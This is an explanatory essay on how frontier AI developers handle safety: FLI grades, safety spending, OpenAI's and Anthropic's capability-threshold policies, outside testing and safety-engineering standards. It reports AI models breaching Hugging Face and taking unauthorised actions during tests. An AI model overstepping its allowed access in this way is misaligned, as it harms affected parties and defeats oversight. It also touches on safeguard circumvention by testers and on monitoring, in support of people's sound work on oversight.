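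The Future of Life Institute concludes that the leading companies are moving towards transformative AI at unprecedented speed without credible plans to control it. Panel members found that even the top three had "no explicit safety strategy". One called Anthropic's plan for reducing the danger "sensible but entirely inadequate".

A company pursuing AGI could get a low grade for its safety plan even if the pursuit hadn't made it less careful, because a more powerful system requires a better plan. Suppose two companies have identical safety teams, and one wants to build a translation tool while the other wants to build superintelligence. The same precautions might be ample for the translation tool but far from enough for the superintelligence. A low grade for the second company would reflect the difficulty of its task, even if it spent far more on safety than it would have without that ambition.

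Differences between companies offer little evidence that AGI ambitions make developers less careful. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all made very powerful AI central to their plans, and they received the three highest grades for existential safety. Mistral, whose leaders tend to play down extreme risks, received an F. But DeepSeek and xAI, which are also ambitious, received Fs too, so ambition does not guarantee care. The top three companies are rich, publish a great deal and employ many safety researchers, any of which could explain their grades. All nine companies build advanced general-purpose models, so there is no group without such ambitions to compare them with.

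The change since winter is more worrying. Of the eight companies in both editions, four received lower grades, three stayed the same and only Meta improved. Reviewers particularly criticized companies that had weakened their promises to pause, including Anthropic, which had removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. Some of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added indicators on safety incidents and military use and one new expert to its panel. For the first time, xAI also did not return the survey, so the experts had less information about it.

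The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish a poor safety strategy from poor disclosure. A company that does good safety work in secret would get a low grade. A company could also get a grade that is too high, because the institute has to assume that companies' official reports are true.

The institute's campaigning could also affect the grades it gives. It organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and one indicator in the index records whether a company has endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could lose marks on that indicator for disagreeing with the policy, however good its safeguards are. The indicator is only one of ten for information sharing, so it can't explain the failing grades for existential safety. Several panel members also have strong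 public views on AI risk. Their expertise is relevant, but less worried experts might have given better grades on the same evidence.

The grades are based on evidence through June 3, so they do not reflect the training pauses, OpenAI's new monitoring or Anthropic's delay. The winter edition will be a better test of whether the warnings of 2026 changed what companies do.

### How much developers spend on safety

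Spending figures could show more directly whether developers become more careful as they expect AGI sooner, but few exist, and they measure different things.

The best figure for compute comes from Anthropic, which estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The company warned that this share does not represent its whole safety effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a leading model. A researcher who spends a month interviewing biologists about a model's dangers, for example, may use almost no compute. The 6% is also a share of research and development compute only, which excludes the compute used to serve customers. If research and development used half of all Anthropic's compute, safety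 work would use 3% of the total.

This single week can't show a trend, but it provides a baseline because it came before the late July incidents and Amodei's call for a slowdown.

OpenAI said that one of its safeguards, a new monitoring system, adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers, and that the company would not pass this cost on to customers. This figure is unrelated to the 20% that OpenAI promised its Superalignment team. The overall cost depends on how much work the system covers. If it covered a quarter of OpenAI's compute, it would raise the total by 5%.

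In a Bloomberg opinion column, Parmy Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at four leading developers, or 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and only two or three at xAI. It is unclear how she defined safety staff, and a different definition could change the count a great deal. For instance, adding the 150 engineers whom Anthropic moved to security would raise the total by 40%.

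The Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without saying how large they were.

Even a large safety staff can read only a small part of what AI agents do. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 agent conversations a week for further examination and passes only about 50 of them to people. Automated systems handle the rest, so the number of human reviewers is a poor measure of how much activity the company checks.

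Spending figures are even scarcer. No leading developer appears to have published the share of its budget spent on safety. Epoch AI divides the spending of Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai into research compute, other compute, staff and everything else, with no category for safety. It could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from the rest of the company's expenses, which came to about $9.7 billion in 2025.

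In its survey response, OpenAI pointed to a $25 billion commitment by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation but did not say how much would go to curing diseases and how much to protecting society from AI. The commitment is also separate from the company's own safety budget.

A developer could publish better figures without revealing its research. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log the processor hours each piece of work uses and disclose how many go to making models more capable. They think strong auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. Figures that accurate would show a large move away from capability research but might miss a small change in safety's share.

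Anthropic plans to let its outside evaluators monitor measurements like the ones it published in September. If it also repeats the compute estimate for one week of the pretraining delay, the result will show whether safety's share of compute has risen from the 6% it recorded in July.

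## Do capability thresholds turn findings into safeguards?

Anthropic and OpenAI have published policies that set out what they must do if a model turns out to have a dangerous ability. These policies are meant to tie safeguards to measured capability, so that a model gets the same protection whether the company's leaders call it AGI or a coding tool. But someone at the company still has to decide whether the model has reached the threshold. Deciding that it has can mean weeks of delay and a large computing bill, which gives the company a reason to prefer a milder description of the model's abilities.

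### The parts of an if-then policy

An if-then policy needs a named capability, a test for it, a safeguard that becomes compulsory if the model has the capability, and someone who decides whether it does. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Each area has a "High" threshold and a more serious "Critical" one. For cybersecurity they are:

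| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful security flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a general goal |
| Duty | Secure the model, guard against misuse before release, and guard against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |

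OpenAI begins with automated tests and chooses in advance the scores that would suggest a model has reached a threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, weighs the results with other evidence and can ask for closer study. The group then recommends what to do, but OpenAI's leadership makes the decision and a board committee oversees it, so a high score alone does not determine the outcome.

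The framework requires OpenAI to stop at the Critical level but does not list the safeguards that would allow it to start again. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. If it reached the threshold before that update, OpenAI would have to stop, write the standard itself and judge whether it had met it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that the framework generally does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, so it "isn't much of a commitment".

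OpenAI may also lower its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would have to confirm this rigorously, announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and judge that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully. The clause still makes safeguards depend on competition as well as on the model's capabilities.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

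Anthropic published the first policy of this type, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels mostly blank, because it could not yet tell what much stronger models would need.

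Anthropic reviewed its own compliance with the policy after a year and found several lapses, which it lists in its public record of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic thought the lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests to six months to avoid rushing them, although infrequent tests, like rushed ones, can miss abilities.

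The policy had its clearest success in May 2025, when Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards. These protect mainly against people with modest resources and expertise who want a model's help with chemical or biological weapons. They include filters on requests and answers, limits on access and tighter security. In its explanation of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to build more accurate filters and describes the costs as reasonable.

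In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Earlier versions had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The change shows that a developer can alter a requirement at about the time it has to comply, although Anthropic called the revision minor and few companies could stop a skilled insider.

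Anthropic had trouble deciding whether its models had reached a threshold, and found the thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing did not show that the risk was high, because a model that knows biology may not be able to help someone make a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Stronger models are also available by the time such studies finish.

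Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards even though it was unsure they were required. This worked because those safeguards were manageable, but the same precaution would be much harder to justify for a safeguard that might stop the company from training models.

Anthropic had the same difficulty with a threshold for AI research. A model would cross it if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out and that doing so relied on more subjective judgements than it would like.

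Two weeks later, Anthropic removed that threshold in version 3.0. A model now has to be able to compress two years of AI progress into one, previously Anthropic's definition of the next threshold up. In version 3.1, Anthropic added that this means doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough.

This can easily look like Anthropic moving the threshold as its model approached it. But the company had already promised a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 that same day. The report did not depend on the model crossing the threshold, so doubtful cases still received some scrutiny.

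### Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 removed this commitment. Anthropic gave three reasons:

- Ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade others that the danger was real.
- Governments had come to favour competitiveness and growth over safety rules.
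- No company could meet the strictest requirements alone. RAND had described the highest level of security for model weights, intended to stop the most capable states, as "currently not possible".

Anthropic also used the logic of the race models, arguing that if it paused alone, less careful developers could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

Williams and Freund largely accept the argument about acting alone. They add that the old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They think it was better to drop the promise openly, because keeping it and then using the footnote would have given the company a reason to understate the danger of its models.

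They also take the critics' objections seriously. Some people had understood the promise as binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them, so its new promises may be less credible. Other companies may follow its example without adding anything in return. And releasing a dangerous model would now do less damage to Anthropic's reputation, since it would no longer be breaking its word.

Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections, and Version 3.0 adds regular reports on the overall risk from the company's models and a public list of non-binding safety goals. Williams and Freund think Anthropic could also have committed to minimum staffing or investment for those goals. That would have been a firm promise about spending, which none of the thresholds provides.

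By May 2026 the policy had reached version 3.3, and Anthropic had clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Williams and Freund had thought the company unlikely ever to pause, even under the old policy. Yet it paused some training in the summer of 2026 and delayed pretraining its next model in November, when no policy required it to. However, outsiders have no standard for judging when such a pause should start or end.

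### OpenAI and Astra

OpenAI still had a written duty to halt when it tested Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, said the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the model. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

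On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave more detail about the company's two-week training pause. Many of Astra's workloads had yet to move to more secure systems. Monitoring added a 20% overhead, and OpenAI wrote that the security changes had also brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical threshold and said that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI released the model on September 3.

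A possible breach of the threshold was enough to change what OpenAI did, since it restricted Astra 25 days before it formally confirmed the classification. But it never stopped all development of the model, and by the time it confirmed the Critical level it had also decided that its safeguards were sufficient. The framework allows work to resume once OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards, but outsiders had no earlier version of the standard for suitability to compare those safeguards with.

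OpenAI was still rewriting the framework in mid-August (Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)), although it had once expected to finish an update before any model reached the Critical level. On November 18, eleven weeks after Astra's release, it published safeguards for each stage from research to release (日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026)).

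### How much of the spending came from the July incident

Some of these measures would probably have happened without the finding about Astra. OpenAI's models had breached Hugging Face in July, and Astra was not one of them. In August OpenAI named both the incident and the finding as reasons for its new safeguards. It told reporters that the measures were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. But its September post describes the two-week pause as something it did after the incident, to strengthen its training systems. The company's own accounts allow a rough division:

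| Measure | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Pausing research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | The July incident |
| Pausing training for two weeks | Mainly the July incident |
| Monitoring training and tests with tools, for GPT-5.6 Sol and stronger models | The July incident and general progress, since OpenAI rated Sol only as High |
| Monitoring everything else Astra did with tools | The Astra finding |
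| Applying the strictest security to Astra | The Astra finding |
| Limiting access to Astra's cyber functions at release | The Astra finding |

If OpenAI used 100 units of computing power on the training and tests in the third row and 50 on the work in the fourth, monitoring at a 20% overhead would use another 30 units, 10 of them because of the Astra finding. OpenAI has not published the real amounts, so nobody outside the company can say whether the threshold caused a tenth of the extra computing power use or most of it.

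Anthropic's models also took unauthorised actions during tests that summer, and the company also paused training. It did so even though it had dropped its commitment to pause and version 3.0 of its policy had no cyber threshold. This suggests that an incident can lead a company to pause without a written duty to do so. The threshold probably mattered more for the restrictions specific to Astra, because Astra had caused no incident that would explain them.

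The incident also raised doubts about OpenAI's earlier classifications. Several experts thought the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased system, had already met the Critical definition (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*). If so, the duty to halt development began in July. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about this, and in August it repeated that it had assessed Sol as High.

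Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, thought that on a plain reading the models had crossed the threshold. But he conceded that the wording was open to dispute. The definition requires a model to exploit flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws used in July were serious enough.

### The AGI label carried no duties

Fried reports that Greg Brockman ended OpenAI's briefing on the release of Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". This did not add to the company's obligations, which would have been the same if he had called Astra a modest improvement. The framework mentions AGI in its statement of OpenAI's mission but not in any of its thresholds, and the safety overview that OpenAI published with Astra does not mention AGI at all.

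AGI would also make a poor threshold, because an if-then policy needs a test. The AI researcher Toby Walsh said in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that there is no single test for AGI and probably never will be. The OpenAI threshold closest to AGI is for AI that can fully automate AI research, but a model could meet several definitions of AGI without reaching that threshold.

Expectations of AGI may still have influenced the policy itself. In the first version of the framework, OpenAI (2023) wrote that it was becoming more careful about developing models "as our systems get closer to AGI". This supports the idea that belief in AGI can lead a company to write stricter rules, though companies also publish such policies for other reasons, such as hoping to shape the law.

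### Reasons to classify a model as less capable

A developer that is unsure whether its model has crossed a threshold has to weigh the cost of the required safeguards against the losses it might suffer without them. Suppose the safeguards would cost $200 million in delay and computing power, and the company expects to lose $1 billion if the model has crossed the threshold and it does nothing. The company then expects to save money by declaring a crossing only if it thinks the chance of one is above 20%. If the safeguards cost $600 million, the chance has to be above 60%. A stricter requirement can therefore make a company less willing to admit that the requirement applies.

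Anthropic has acknowledged this incentive. Williams and Freund report that it rewrote its policy partly because the old version discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a costly threshold. The incentive may also help explain why Anthropic readily applied ASL-3, which it could afford, when in doubt. Astra is a counterexample, since OpenAI declared it Critical at considerable cost. But after the July breach, OpenAI stood to lose far more from being caught understating a model's abilities. A "Critical" rating also advertises a powerful product to customers who work in cyber defence.

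OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, the report on safety testing that usually accompanies its models. A spokesperson said that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so would not get a separate card, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). OpenAI had also announced that the model beat some of its existing models on certain tests, especially in programming.

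The two statements are compatible, because a model can improve on some older ones without being the strongest available. OpenAI also referred CyberScoop to the part of the framework that limits its scope to models with a plausible chance of reaching a new threshold, and to a 2023 policy of prioritising safety tests for models more powerful than any in the industry.

However, the framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A bank choosing a model for customer service needs to know about much smaller failures. A critic quoted by CyberScoop expected businesses to use GPT-4.1 widely. Those businesses' need for the test results had little to do with whether the model was at the frontier.

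### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A disagreement about one phrase in OpenAI's framework became a legal question in February 2026. California's SB 53, which took effect that January, requires large AI developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks and forbids misleading statements about compliance. A developer that breaks the law could face millions of dollars in fines.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in early February. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treats it as the company's first model with High cyber capability. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition, but classified it as High as a precaution because it had passed all three relevant tests.

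For a model with High cyber capability, the framework requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour, such as deception or sabotage, before large-scale internal use. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not put these in place and had therefore broken the law. OpenAI denied this. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the company argued the safeguards were necessary only if the model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without direction. OpenAI's tests had not shown this ability, though the company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it. It also called the framework's wording ambiguous.

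The framework's text gives each side some support. It lists protection against misbehaviour among the safeguards for High cyber capability, with no condition about autonomy. But the nearby description of the risk refers to cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which fits OpenAI's explanation of what the safeguards were for. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, found the documents clear and thought OpenAI should have admitted that it had not followed its plan.

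OpenAI used different standards of proof for the two abilities. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule this out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because tests had not demonstrated it. If OpenAI had applied the first standard to both, it would have needed the extra safeguards. The model's system card contains some evidence of persistence. CAISI, a US government testing centre, found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. That falls short of carrying out a whole attack without direction, but it makes long-range autonomy harder to rule out.

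The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Johnston called the alleged violation embarrassing because the law only requires a company to follow its own plan and be honest about it, and the company can choose the plan and change it as needed.

SB 53 could therefore have the same side effect as the FTC's advertising rule, which makes precise claims riskier than vague ones. A developer that promises a specific safeguard at a specific threshold can break the law by failing to provide it, while a violation is harder to prove if the developer only promised to "take appropriate measures". Anthropic and OpenAI now publish separate documents on their legal obligations. OpenAI (2026) explains that its voluntary framework includes practices beyond what the law requires. Courts have not yet tested how far those extra promises are enforceable.

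### Who can check a classification

OpenAI and Anthropic classify their own models, and outsiders mostly see what the companies choose to show them. Under OpenAI's framework, the company brings in outside testers if it decides that a release warrants them. CAISI, its British counterpart and the research group Apollo Research examined GPT-5.3-Codex. The British testers found a general way around the cyber safeguards in about ten hours. They could report the weakness, but OpenAI decided whether to release the model.

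There is also some doubt about who does the checking within OpenAI. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, in July 2026. OpenAI says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

Most outside evaluators receive a model shortly before its release. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some say they now get days instead of weeks, often over a connection shared with other testers that limits how much they can run. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, pointed out that companies give this access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". An evaluator who publicly disputes a classification may not get to test the next model.

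Testing just before release can also be too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with the wrong goals could do harm during training or internal tests. The July breach is an example. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products would have prevented it, but the models were still in testing.

Amodei proposed in September that evaluators work inside a developer over a longer period, which could address part of this problem. These embedded evaluators could examine a model before the company classifies it, compare the classification with internal test results, and check whether a threshold changed as a model approached it. But the public may not see what they find, as the redactions in METR's October assessment of Anthropic show.

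Access also gives an evaluator no power over the decision. Anthropic has moved slightly towards independent control, but Williams and Freund conclude that it is still largely "grading its own homework". Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, has been able to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers. Otherwise, the policy requires an outside review only if the model is extremely capable and Anthropic has significantly redacted the report.

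Governments do not fill the gap. The American review of Astra before its release was voluntary, and the European Commission can evaluate a model only after it goes on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026).

### The expert panel for AGI

OpenAI once agreed to let independent experts check one of its capability claims, that it had reached AGI, but the purpose was mainly to settle a commercial question. Its partnership with Microsoft had treated AGI as a turning point since 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the term through later agreements. Under the 2023 contract, according to documents reported by The Information, OpenAI would have reached AGI only when its systems could generate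 about $100 billion in profit for its earliest investors, even if a model had already met every cognitive definition of AGI.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). If the panel confirmed AGI, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, unless those rights had already expired in 2030. The announcement mentions safety only briefly, in a condition that Microsoft's rights to models developed after AGI would come with "appropriate safety guardrails".

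OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gave it a reason to declare AGI early, whereas a safety threshold gives a developer a reason to declare a dangerous capability late. Microsoft stood to lose money from a false declaration and could insist on an independent check. If OpenAI failed to recognize that a model had crossed a cyber threshold, the people harmed, such as the users of a hospital's computer system, would have no contract with OpenAI and could not demand such a check.

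The panel never became important. On April 27, 2026, the companies amended the agreement so that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports that it is gone. OpenAI no longer had to convince a panel when Brockman said four months later that he believed the company had reached AGI.

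## Can a system described as general be tested to ordinary safety standards?

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher, argued in a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday* that a system meant to do everything cannot be tested properly. If they are right, a company building AGI can't make it safe by spending more on tests, because no suitable tests exist.

### The argument from scope

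Gebru and Torres's argument has four steps:

1. To show that a system is safe, engineers test it against a stated scope, meaning the tasks, users and conditions for which they intend it.
2. AGI has no such scope, because its builders intend it for any task in any circumstances.
3. So nobody can design appropriate tests of what an AGI should and should not be used for.
4. A system without appropriate tests is unsafe, so developers should build well-scoped systems instead.

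The argument also applies to products already on sale. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper, quotes the paper's claim that the pursuit of AGI has already produced systems that are "unscoped and thus unsafe". Much of the paper traces the goal of AGI to the eugenics movement, but the argument about testing doesn't depend on that history.

Gebru's argument starts from earlier work as a circuit designer. Electronic components come with datasheets that report tests and list permitted uses, so an engineer can see that a part is suitable for railways but not for life support. Gebru proposed similar sheets for AI datasets and models. In The Markup's *Building Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Gebru doubted that companies would pay for them voluntarily, since doing the job properly might take five people instead of one and three years instead of a month. Gebru therefore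 wanted a law requiring companies to prove they had done the tests.

The second step combines two problems. One is that AGI has no agreed definition, which a developer could get round by choosing one and testing for it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues warn that sceptics of AGI, including Gebru and Torres, risk misjudging the target of their criticism. The harder problem is that a definition may be too broad to test. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* quotes one definition as "a universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment". Even if everyone accepted it, testers could not list every environment or take a fair sample of them.

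The fourth step goes too far as worded, because a system that nobody has tested may still be safe. The argument does support the weaker conclusion that nobody can show the system to be safe, and that is enough for a regulator who puts the burden of proof on the developer.

Globaia illustrates the argument with Galactica, a model that Meta advertised in 2022 as able to summarise academic papers, solve maths problems "and more". Meta withdrew the public demo after three days because users had got it to produce nonsense that sounded authoritative. But Meta could have tested the summaries and the maths. Only "and more" was untestable, so the example is stronger evidence of too little testing than of a system that couldn't be tested.

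A system's narrow scope does not guarantee good tests. Gebru told The Markup about a Palestinian man who was arrested after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". Translation is a well-defined task, but the software still made a dangerous mistake, and its fluent output hid the error.

### How engineers decide what is safe enough

Safety engineers begin with what a system is for and where it will operate. They list the ways it could cause harm, set a limit on how often each may happen, and gather evidence that the system stays within those limits. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, explain that a "safety case" organizes this evidence into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined environment. Aviation regulators, for example, approve a particular aircraft design against particular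 requirements and have no test for a "generic" vehicle.

Someone has to decide how much harm is acceptable, because tests cannot determine that limit. In *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (1981), Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, proposed two numbers for a person's yearly risk of death from a nuclear plant. The first was an upper limit of 10⁻⁴, about the level of risk that people accept in everyday life. The second was a much lower target for designers, which left a margin for errors in their estimates.

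Khlaaf and West quote both numbers, but the lower one contains a mistake. The upper limit of 10⁻⁴ correctly converts to 100 deaths a year per million people. They give the lower target as 10⁻⁸, or "0.1 deaths/yr/million", but 10⁻⁸ is 0.01 deaths per million, and 0.1 per million is 10⁻⁷. The same mismatch is in the abstract of Starr's original article, so Khlaaf and West did not introduce it. The abstract also puts the target at about a hundredth of the minimal risk from natural hazards, but it gives no figure for that risk, so either number could be right. The tenfold difference doesn't affect Khlaaf and West's argument.

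The nuclear industry's limits have been presented as a well-established precedent, but regulators took a long time to agree on them. Congress required "adequate protection" of the public in 1954 without defining it. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, no method of calculating a reactor's overall risk existed until 1975. Regulatory staff suggested in 1973 that serious accidents should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, and an advisory committee proposed the same figure in 1976. But the staff counted any accident that exceeded certain radiation doses, while the committee meant one as bad as the crash of a mid-sized jet. The Commission issued its final safety goal policy in 1986, seven years after the accident at Three Mile Island.

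Solomon and Nelson (1982), in *An Evaluation of Alternative Safety Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, compared about 90 proposed limits and found little consensus. Some differed by orders of magnitude but had equally plausible justifications. Limits also vary between industries and countries. Water Power Magazine's *Tolerable loss of life criteria from various organisations* lists limits from 10⁻³ a year for a Canadian power company to 10⁻⁶ a year for new facilities in the Netherlands. The Dutch limit for existing facilities is ten times higher.

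Safety engineering therefore has no ready-made limit for AI, but it requires anyone who sets one to state a number, say which harms it covers and defend it.

### Arms races and weaker standards

Khlaaf and West argue that AI developers and AI safety organisations have avoided this discipline. Nuclear engineers worked out strict limits during an arms race with the Soviet Union. AI companies, by contrast, cite a race with China and speculative "existential" risks as reasons to deploy AI quickly, and in effect decide for themselves how much risk the public should bear. According to Khlaaf and West, they have also kept the vocabulary of safety engineering while changing what it means:

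| Term | In safety engineering | In AI development, according to Khlaaf and West |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Preventing a system from harming people, the environment or other assets in a specific use | Making a model follow human intentions, or limiting the spread of its capabilities |
| Safety case | Evidence that a system meets a limit set beforehand | In Google DeepMind's framework, a basis for setting the target |
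| Red-teaming | A staged attack to see whether an organisation detects it and responds | Probing a model for harmful outputs |

The change matters because a buyer may assume from the familiar words that a system meets the familiar standards. Khlaaf and West also object to promises that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", because they don't define catastrophe or give an acceptable probability. OpenAI's framework, which ties safeguards to capability thresholds, does at least define severe harm in deaths and dollars.

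The US Department of Defense set up Task Force Lima to work out how to evaluate general-purpose models for military use. The task force focused on what the models could do and ended with the creation of a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation", which has published little about its test methods. In Gaza, the Israeli military used general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted messages to help choose targets, despite evidence that the models were poor at Arabic. It also estimated how many civilians were in an area from mobile phone data, a method that missed children without phones and anyone whose phone was off.

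These cases show that armed forces used AI without the evidence that a traditional safety case would require, but not that talk of an arms race was the reason. Israel was at war, which creates pressure to use new tools quickly regardless of any rhetoric about China. Secrecy also makes it hard to know which tests were done. To show that arms-race rhetoric lowered standards, a researcher would need to compare similar military systems, or the same programme's test requirements before and after officials adopted that argument.

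Khlaaf and West also wrote in 2025 that the neural networks behind these models cannot solve tasks outside their training data, a claim that is hard to reconcile with Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. But success at new games is no evidence that a model will translate an intercepted message correctly, so their call for tests of each military use is still justified.

### What a clean test can show

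Once a system has a scope and a limit, statistics can show how much testing the limit requires. Suppose a system fails at an unknown rate p, and testers run n independent trials without a single failure. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. The bound is therefore about

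p = 3/n.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 0.1%. The true rate may be much lower, but the test can't show that. The table applies the rule to safety integrity levels (SILs), an engineering scale for how often a protective system may fail when needed. The last column assumes that each result costs $2 to check, as in the earlier inspection model.

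| Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean trials needed | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (SIL 1) | 30 | $60 |
| 1% (SIL 2) | 300 | $600 |
| 0.1% (SIL 3) | 3,000 | $6,000 |
| 0.01% (SIL 4) | 30,000 | $60,000 |
| One in a million | 3 million | $6 million |

Each tenfold improvement in safety takes ten times as much testing to demonstrate. In their 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock showed how quickly this becomes impractical. At the time, about 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse than human drivers, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars more than 12 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

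As Starr noted, nuclear engineers estimate the risk of an accident by analysing the reactor's design. They did not have to run reactors for three million years to support a limit of one accident in a million years. If a pump and its backup each fail once in 1,000 demands, and the failures are independent, both will fail once in a million demands. Engineers can therefore test each pump a few thousand times instead of testing the pair millions of times. Nobody can yet divide a language model into parts with known failure rates. A deployer can put separate safeguards around the model, but they may fail in the same cases as the model. In Anthropic's test of Claude Code, people stopped only 5% of the dangerous commands that the automated checker had missed.

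The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Suppose a system for reading invoices makes errors on 0.01% of typed invoices and 5% of handwritten ones. A firm tests it on 3,000 typed invoices and probably sees no errors, which would support an upper limit of 0.1% on the error rate for typed invoices. But if a tenth of the invoices that arrive later are handwritten, the overall error rate is about 0.51%, five times that limit.

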